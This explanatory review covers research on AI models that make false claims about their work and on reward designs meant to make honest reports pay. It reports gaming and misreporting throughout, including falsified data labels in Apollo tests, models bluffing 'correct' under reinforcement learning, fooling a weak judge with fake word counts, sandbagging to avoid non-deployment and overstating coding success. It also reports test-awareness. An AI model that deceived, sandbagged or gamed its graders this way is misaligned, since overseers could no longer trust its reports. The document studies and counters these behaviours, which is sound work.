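In a new simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (about 1 in 1,600 tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (about 1 in 740). Sol's rate had been about 1 in 400 in July, which shows how much these rates depend on the tasks and the labelling. Less serious flags were far more common, at 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. In coding work, less serious misbehaviour includes overstating confidence and success, so exaggeration may be much more common than the rates of serious flags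 suggest.

OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout its training, from the initial data to the grading during reinforcement learning, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reward. But they show that a model can go through extensive reinforcement learning and still make fewer false claims than its predecessor.

In its reasoning, Astra also mentioned more often that it might be in a test (9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol). When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, though a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them.

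In one of Apollo Research's tests, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim to a human or withheld a correction. When told in the prompt that inaccurate data would harm models' welfare, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. Apollo doesn't regard the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had little time for testing and the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort.

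Falsified labels are harder to detect than o3's claim to have used a laptop. Anyone who knew that o3 had no code tool could tell that the claim was false. But if a model writes the data that people would use to check its work, its report can match those data even when both are wrong. An execution record is useful evidence only if the surrounding software writes it and the model can't change it.

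## Rewards for claims that nobody checks and rewards for honest reports

Rewarding a claim that nobody checks can teach a model to make the claim whether or not it is true. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) work out how much a developer must reward honest work to prevent this. Their main example is a model that judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which software can check by running the function. It can also answer CORRECT, which tests can't fully confirm, because a function can pass them all and still fail on some other input.

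Answering CORRECT earns a reward of b whether or not the function works. Answering BUGGY earns r if the counterexample works and nothing otherwise. On a buggy function, bluffing with CORRECT therefore always earns b, while looking for the bug earns r only some of the time.

### When a bluff earns more than an honest attempt

Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work on buggy functions. Suppose GRPO samples n answers about one buggy function, and k of them are bluffs. The other n − k answers are attempts at a counterexample and earn pr on average, so the average reward in the group is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting this from the average reward for each kind of answer gives the expected advantages:

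A(bluff) = ((n − k)/n) · (b − pr)

A(attempt) = (k/n) · (pr − b)

The two always have opposite signs. Training favours honest attempts when pr > b, or equivalently when pr/b > 1. This is the two-kind selection rule with average rewards in place of success rates.

If the model can find the bug 70% of the time (p = 0.7), attempts earn more than bluffs on average only when r, the reward for a proven bug, exceeds b/0.7, or about 1.43 times b, the reward for an unproven "correct". Suppose that b is 1 and a group contains four bluffs and four attempts. If r is also 1, attempts earn 0.7 on average, so their average advantage is −0.15 and the bluffs' is +0.15. If r is 1.6, attempts earn 1.12 on average and their average advantage is +0.06. Giving the same reward for a proven bug and an unproven "correct" therefore teaches the model to bluff, even though it can usually find the bug.

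These formulas leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as the experiments did. Including that division would move the threshold, which would fall to r = b for one of the models.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the condition in three settings.

| Setting | Answer that earns b without a check | Answer that earns r after a check | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions, half with a planted bug | CORRECT | BUGGY, with a working counterexample | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini |
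| Datalog puzzles, which ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules | DERIVABLE, without a valid proof | UNDERIVABLE, with a full list of what does follow | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Grade-school mathematics | "I don't know" | A correct number | Qwen2.5-1.5B |

In the first two settings, honesty is the share of buggy functions that the model calls buggy, or of underivable goals that it calls underivable. In the mathematics setting, the unchecked answer is an admission that the model doesn't know, so honesty is the share of problems that it answers. A run counts as collapsed if its final honesty is 20% or less.

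No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, and some runs slightly below 1 did not collapse either. The code runs were a less precise test of the threshold at 1, because both models collapsed at 0.95 and clearly avoided collapse only at 2.

A model that calls a buggy function correct might have become worse at spotting bugs. The researchers checked for this in the easier Datalog puzzles with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning and left it unchanged. In the ten collapsed models, it still scored a derivable goal above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. The models still represented whether a goal was derivable but had stopped reporting it, so "bluffing" seems a fair description.

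### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The condition pr/b > 1 considers only buggy functions, but the training data also contain correct ones, for which CORRECT is the right answer. Training on these makes CORRECT more likely, and because the network uses the same parameters for every question, the change carries over to buggy functions. Allowing for this, honesty rises at a given step when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o · c)/(W_t · b)

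Here p̃ is the success rate of counterexamples, weighted toward functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t measures how undecided the model is across the buggy functions, and W_o does the same for the correct ones. Each function adds h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model answers BUGGY. A function that the model calls buggy half the time adds 0.25, and one that it calls buggy 1% of the time adds about 0.01. The constant c is the reward for the right verdict minus the reward for the wrong one on correct functions. The coupling s compares how far the verdict on a buggy function moves after an update on a correct function with how far it moves after an update on another buggy function.

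Before reinforcement learning, κ was about 0.9 to 1.0 for the two code models, so the reward for a working counterexample had to be nearly three times b for honesty to rise from the start. As the model comes to answer CORRECT consistently for the correct functions, W_o and κ both shrink towards zero, and the condition reduces to the simpler one.

A run between the two thresholds should therefore become less honest before it recovers. At pr/b = 1.25, the Qwen coder initially reported 66% of buggy functions as buggy. That share fell to 0% by step 30 and recovered to only 39% by step 100, when training ended. A developer who checked at step 30 would have concluded that the reward had failed.

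In one run, the researchers removed the correct functions from training, which made κ zero. At step 10, the model labeled 92% of buggy functions as buggy, compared with 26% when correct functions were included. But by step 30, it also labeled every correct function as buggy.

### The race between bluffing and improvement

Practice can raise p during training. If pr/b starts slightly below 1, the model initially bluffs more and attempts less, but it gets better at the attempts it still makes. Honesty recovers if p rises enough to push pr/b above 1 before the attempts disappear.

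To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a checker with a lottery. The checker gives r only for valid work. The lottery gives r to honest verdicts at random, with probability equal to the model's success rate before training. Both give the same average reward at the start, but under the lottery a higher success rate doesn't increase the model's reward.

| Datalog puzzles | pr/b at the start | Honesty at the end, checker | Honesty at the end, lottery |
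|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level proofs | 0.80 | 0% in all three runs | 0% |
| Two-level proofs | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| Two-level proofs | 0.95 | 68% to 85% in four runs | 0% to 1% in four runs |
| Two-level proofs | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| Three-level proofs | 0.92 | 20%, 36% and 47% | About 0% in three runs |

At 0.95, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48% in all four checked runs. Meanwhile, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b to about 1.06, and honesty recovered. It never recovered in the lottery runs. A real check therefore catches bad work and also rewards the model for getting better at honest work.

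Near the threshold, the outcome depends on luck. The two checked runs at 0.93 looked alike for 30 steps, and the one that fell further at first ended up more honest. The researchers built a model of the race. Before running the harder puzzles at 0.92, they predicted that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering. None recovered fully, and every lottery run collapsed, as predicted.

### Paying too much, and paying generously at first

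Making r very large teaches the model to report bugs that aren't there. Training that strongly favours BUGGY on buggy functions also makes the model more likely to answer BUGGY on correct ones, and if the ratio pr/b is too high, this effect outweighs the training that favours CORRECT on them. From measurements before training, Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that this happens above a pr/b of about 2.2 for both code models.

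At a ratio of 2, the models reported 79% and 78% of correct functions as correct at the end of training, about the same as before. At a ratio of 3, they reported only 45% and 52% as correct. Honesty as defined here was high in the runs at a ratio of 3, at 93% and 87%, because the measure ignores correct functions. For these code models, almost no ratio made honesty rise from the start without also causing false alarms, though each result comes from a single run.

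Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose training with a high ratio first and lowering it later. The first phase raises p and lets κ fall. The developer can then reduce r once p is high enough to keep pr/b above 1. For example, if p starts at 0.7, setting r to 1.3b gives a pr/b of 0.91, which is too low. If training with an r of 2b raises p to 0.8, the developer can cut r to 1.3b and pr/b will still be 1.04.

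On the harder Datalog puzzles, the high-reward phase raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. After the reward was cut, all three runs stayed at least 67% honest and finished between 78% and 82%. The runs trained with the lower reward from the start finished between 20% and 47% (last row of the table).

The generous phase for those puzzles gave a reward of 1 for either verdict with a valid certificate and 0 without one. Models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout this kind of training. When a developer can check every claim, rewarding only proven ones is simpler than finding the right ratio. This was possible for the puzzles because a Datalog model can prove either verdict. With Python functions, a counterexample can prove that a function is buggy, but the language model has no comparable way to prove that a function is correct.

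### How far the result applies to tools

In all of these experiments, the model writes its counterexample or proof without using any tools, and the software checks it afterwards. The models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and the runs lasted at most 200 steps, so it is unclear how well the exact thresholds apply to large models.

Still, "I ran the tests and they pass" resembles the unchecked CORRECT if the grader rewards a reassuring report without checking the execution record. The honest alternatives, such as finding the bug or admitting that the tests wouldn't run, may earn less, and then the same comparison of average rewards should apply.

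A pure outcome reward, by contrast, does not score the report itself, so *Honesty Is a Race* explains fabrication best when people or language models grade the whole response.

A claim about tests is also easier to check than CORRECT. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) points out that a crashed test runner doesn't justify saying that the tests pass. The execution record shows whether the runner crashed, so a developer can withhold the reward for a false claim that the tests pass. A claim that the program works remains hard to verify, because even a perfect log can't show that the program is free of bugs.

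*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) comes closer to ordinary tool use. It gives a model called ARBITER tools and trains it to judge programs. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the reward rose during training, but accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The researchers then gave little reward for correctly rejecting a program unless the model also produced a counterexample that worked when executed. The model also writes a diagnosis of the fault, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it is correct, so the model could earn nearly full reward with a working counterexample and a wrong diagnosis.

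### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

Developers can also reward honest reports directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the thinking version of GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools the model needed or made them return error codes. A third group lacked something essential, such as the image a question was about.

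The table compares the result with o3. The first three rows give the share of responses that a grader judged deceptive, so lower is better. AbstentionBench contains questions that can't be answered as asked, and its score measures how often the model recognises this, so higher is better.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
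| Chart questions with the image removed | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The improvements are large in the situations that OpenAI trained for and smaller on the more general test. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5 without this training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the new reward.

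A separate 2025 study by Song, Shi and Zhao, cited by Bottman and Oblomkov, found that reinforcement learning made models less willing to decline unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training data, and rewarding refusal only on them, made the models willing to decline again.

A model could exploit a reward for admitting failure by giving up on tasks it can do. Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment shows how badly this can go. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ. Answering is worthwhile on average when

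p − (1 − p)λ > 0, or λ < p/(1 − p)

The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the threshold was about 2.34. When trained with a penalty four times the threshold, it declined at least 99% of the test problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a penalty only 25% above the threshold, it still answered 94%, because training had improved its accuracy enough to make answering worthwhile.

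OpenAI's approach is safer if the reward for an admission applies only to impossible tasks, because a model that always gives up would then lose reward on its ordinary tasks. But many real tasks are possible and still too hard for the model. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. They give a safe fallback an intermediate reward, so that a long shot no longer always earns more than the fallback, but they find that simply adding this reward makes training brittle. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that the model can end up choosing the fallback every time, and then gets almost no learning signal to change course.

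Another limitation is that OpenAI broke its tools during training by disabling them or returning error codes, which may be the easier case. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models tool results that were unusable in eight ways, across 1,024 questions. With a prompt like those used in real products, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, either asserting a value that the result couldn't support or declining with an invented excuse. None were dishonest when the tool returned an explicit error. When the tool reported success but returned an unusable value, such as a redacted, corrupted or outdated one, the rate reached as high as 45.3%. It would be sensible to include these silent failures in training too.

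GPT-5 also didn't learn to be honest about every missing tool. In the tests by Guo and colleagues described earlier, it often didn't disclose that it had no way to download a file.

The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* repeats the GPT-5 deception tests and adds a behaviour that OpenAI had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests that the model calls the calculator for some reason other than to get its result, and a check for failed tools wouldn't catch that.

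### Training models to confess

In these methods, one reward covers both the work and the report on it, so admitting a shortcut can lower the model's reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes rewarding the two separately. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer complied with each, and notes any doubts. A second model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.

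That score never affects the reward for the original answer. If a model cheats on a test and then admits it, it keeps any reward from cheating and gets more for admitting it. Confession training is meant to make cheating visible to developers and doesn't discourage the cheating itself.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its misbehaviour.

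One experiment deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its real length. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

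In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example of how training can reward a model for hacking a task and also for admitting it. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task has a 10% chance of passing, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Hacking then earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can support an admission by pointing to the hack. If the judge accepts the admission more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more than lying.

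This is the condition from *Honesty Is a Race*, applied to admissions and denials. An admission is like a counterexample because it points to a specific fault that the judge can verify, while "I did nothing wrong" is like CORRECT. If both earn the same reward when the judge believes them, a model at fault earns more on average by admitting it only if the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

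If a judge accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials, a model earns more reward by admitting a fault. But when the fault is so subtle that the judge accepts 95% of false denials, lying earns more. In *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, a reader similarly objects that checking a false "this is fine" is as hard as checking the original answer, and doubts that honesty will remain the easiest option as models improve.

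The objection is weaker for false claims about tool use. A judge with the execution record can reject "I ran the tests" if the record shows no such run. The objection is stronger when the model ran something but misrepresents what the result means.

The tests also provoked bad behaviour in the main answer but didn't try to provoke lies in the confession, so a low rate of concealment doesn't show that the training would work on a model already inclined to lie when confessing. OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from confusion, as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model that wrongly believes it ran a program would presumably repeat that claim in its confession.

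Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failed objective. The exception was a test that gave the model a reason to underperform by saying that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In that test, the trained model often reported giving wrong answers but not why it gave them. The researchers also warn that a model may confess honestly to problems that developers ask about but not to problems the developers haven't thought of.

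Asking a model for a separate report may achieve little if the model isn't trained to be honest in it. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a scenario in which a model can hide a pending tool call. The model had to fill in a structured record in the same response as its answer, and the record repeated the answer's account instead of correcting it.

### Checking statements against what the tools returned

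A reward can also compare the model's statements with its evidence. The crop judges in earlier sections reward only the evidence, not what the model says afterwards. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) apply this to a customer-support agent based on Qwen3.6-27B. The agent uses tools to look up customer records and service rules, then answers questions about a referral programme.

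During training, the reward breaks each reply into factual claims and checks them against what the agent retrieved in that conversation. Precision is the share of claims that this evidence supports. Coverage is the share of relevant facts from a human operator's reply that the agent included, adjusted for whether it addressed the customer's need. Only facts that the agent could have verified count towards coverage. The core of the reward is

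precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

Suppose a reply makes five claims, the evidence supports four of them, and coverage is 0.5. The reward is 0.8 × 0.65, or 0.52. Removing the unsupported claim raises it to 0.65. The full reward also includes a small bonus for retrieval and penalties for breaking service rules, missing the customer's need, and writing malformed or very long responses.

The two parts protect against opposite kinds of gaming, because a model rewarded only for precision can avoid mistakes by saying little, while coverage alone lets it add any number of unsupported claims. The table shows the results when Stoianov and colleagues tried each one. A GPT-5.5 judge flagged text answers that contained unsupported statements, contradicted the evidence or broke a service rule.

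| Reward | Text answers with a flagged problem | Responses that met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Equal balance of the two (F1) | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Final reward, with the bonus and penalties | 8.6% | 71.5% |

For comparison, the same model trained to imitate selected GPT-5.5 transcripts had a flagged problem in 13.6% of its text answers. The agent trained with the final reward also gave a text answer more often (88.9% of cases compared with 60.2%), so it didn't improve by answering less often. But it met the customer's need less often (71.5% compared with 80.4%).

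The check on claims does not explain the whole drop in the flagged share. The judge also flags violations of service rules, and adding a penalty for these to an earlier version of the reward lowered the share from 26.7% to 17.2%. A review of live conversations gives more direct evidence about claims. Human assessors found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of answers from the imitation-trained agent and 0.6% from the agent trained with the final reward, based on 800 conversations for each. Neither agent was trained with an ordinary outcome reward, so the study doesn't show how such an agent would have compared.

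Stoianov and colleagues also replaced the trained agent's search results with exactly the right documents. The flagged share barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.2%, so most of the remaining problems came from how the agent used its evidence, not from failing to find it.

*ARCHER* uses a simpler check for calculator calls. When the reference solution needs a calculator, the tool reward gives 0.2 for making a call, 0.2 for including a result with it, and 0.6 if that result matches what the calculator returns. This catches invented results. But in the digit-sum example, a model that had already worked out 115 could call the calculator with 115 + 0 and earn the full tool reward, even though the call didn't help it find the answer.

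*AgentLTL* (2026) uses the execution record, not the agent's own account of its work, to check whether the agent followed the required procedure. In training, average compliance rose from 0.51 to 0.77 and answer accuracy from 0.30 to 0.73. The reward also covered correct answers and similarity to a reference record, because a model rewarded only for compliance could avoid breaking most rules by doing almost nothing.

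Where exact rules aren't available, a language model can do the checking. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) uses grading instructions that cover whether an agent invented tool results or file names, along with broader questions about its reasoning. This method covers more kinds of fabrication than exact rules do, but it is only as reliable as the grader.

All these rewards need an accurate record of what the agent did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can earn credit for work it never did if the reward uses a summary of the log that differs from what ran.

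Even a complete log can't show whether every claim is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 false or unsupported claims into misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations. A reward based on comparing the report with the log could penalise many misreported observations. Overstated success is harder to detect because it can accompany real edits and passing checks. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's initialisation, but its code discarded every SQL statement meant to create the tables. A grader could confirm the edit from the log, but would have to run the code on an empty database and look for the tables to show that the fix didn't work.
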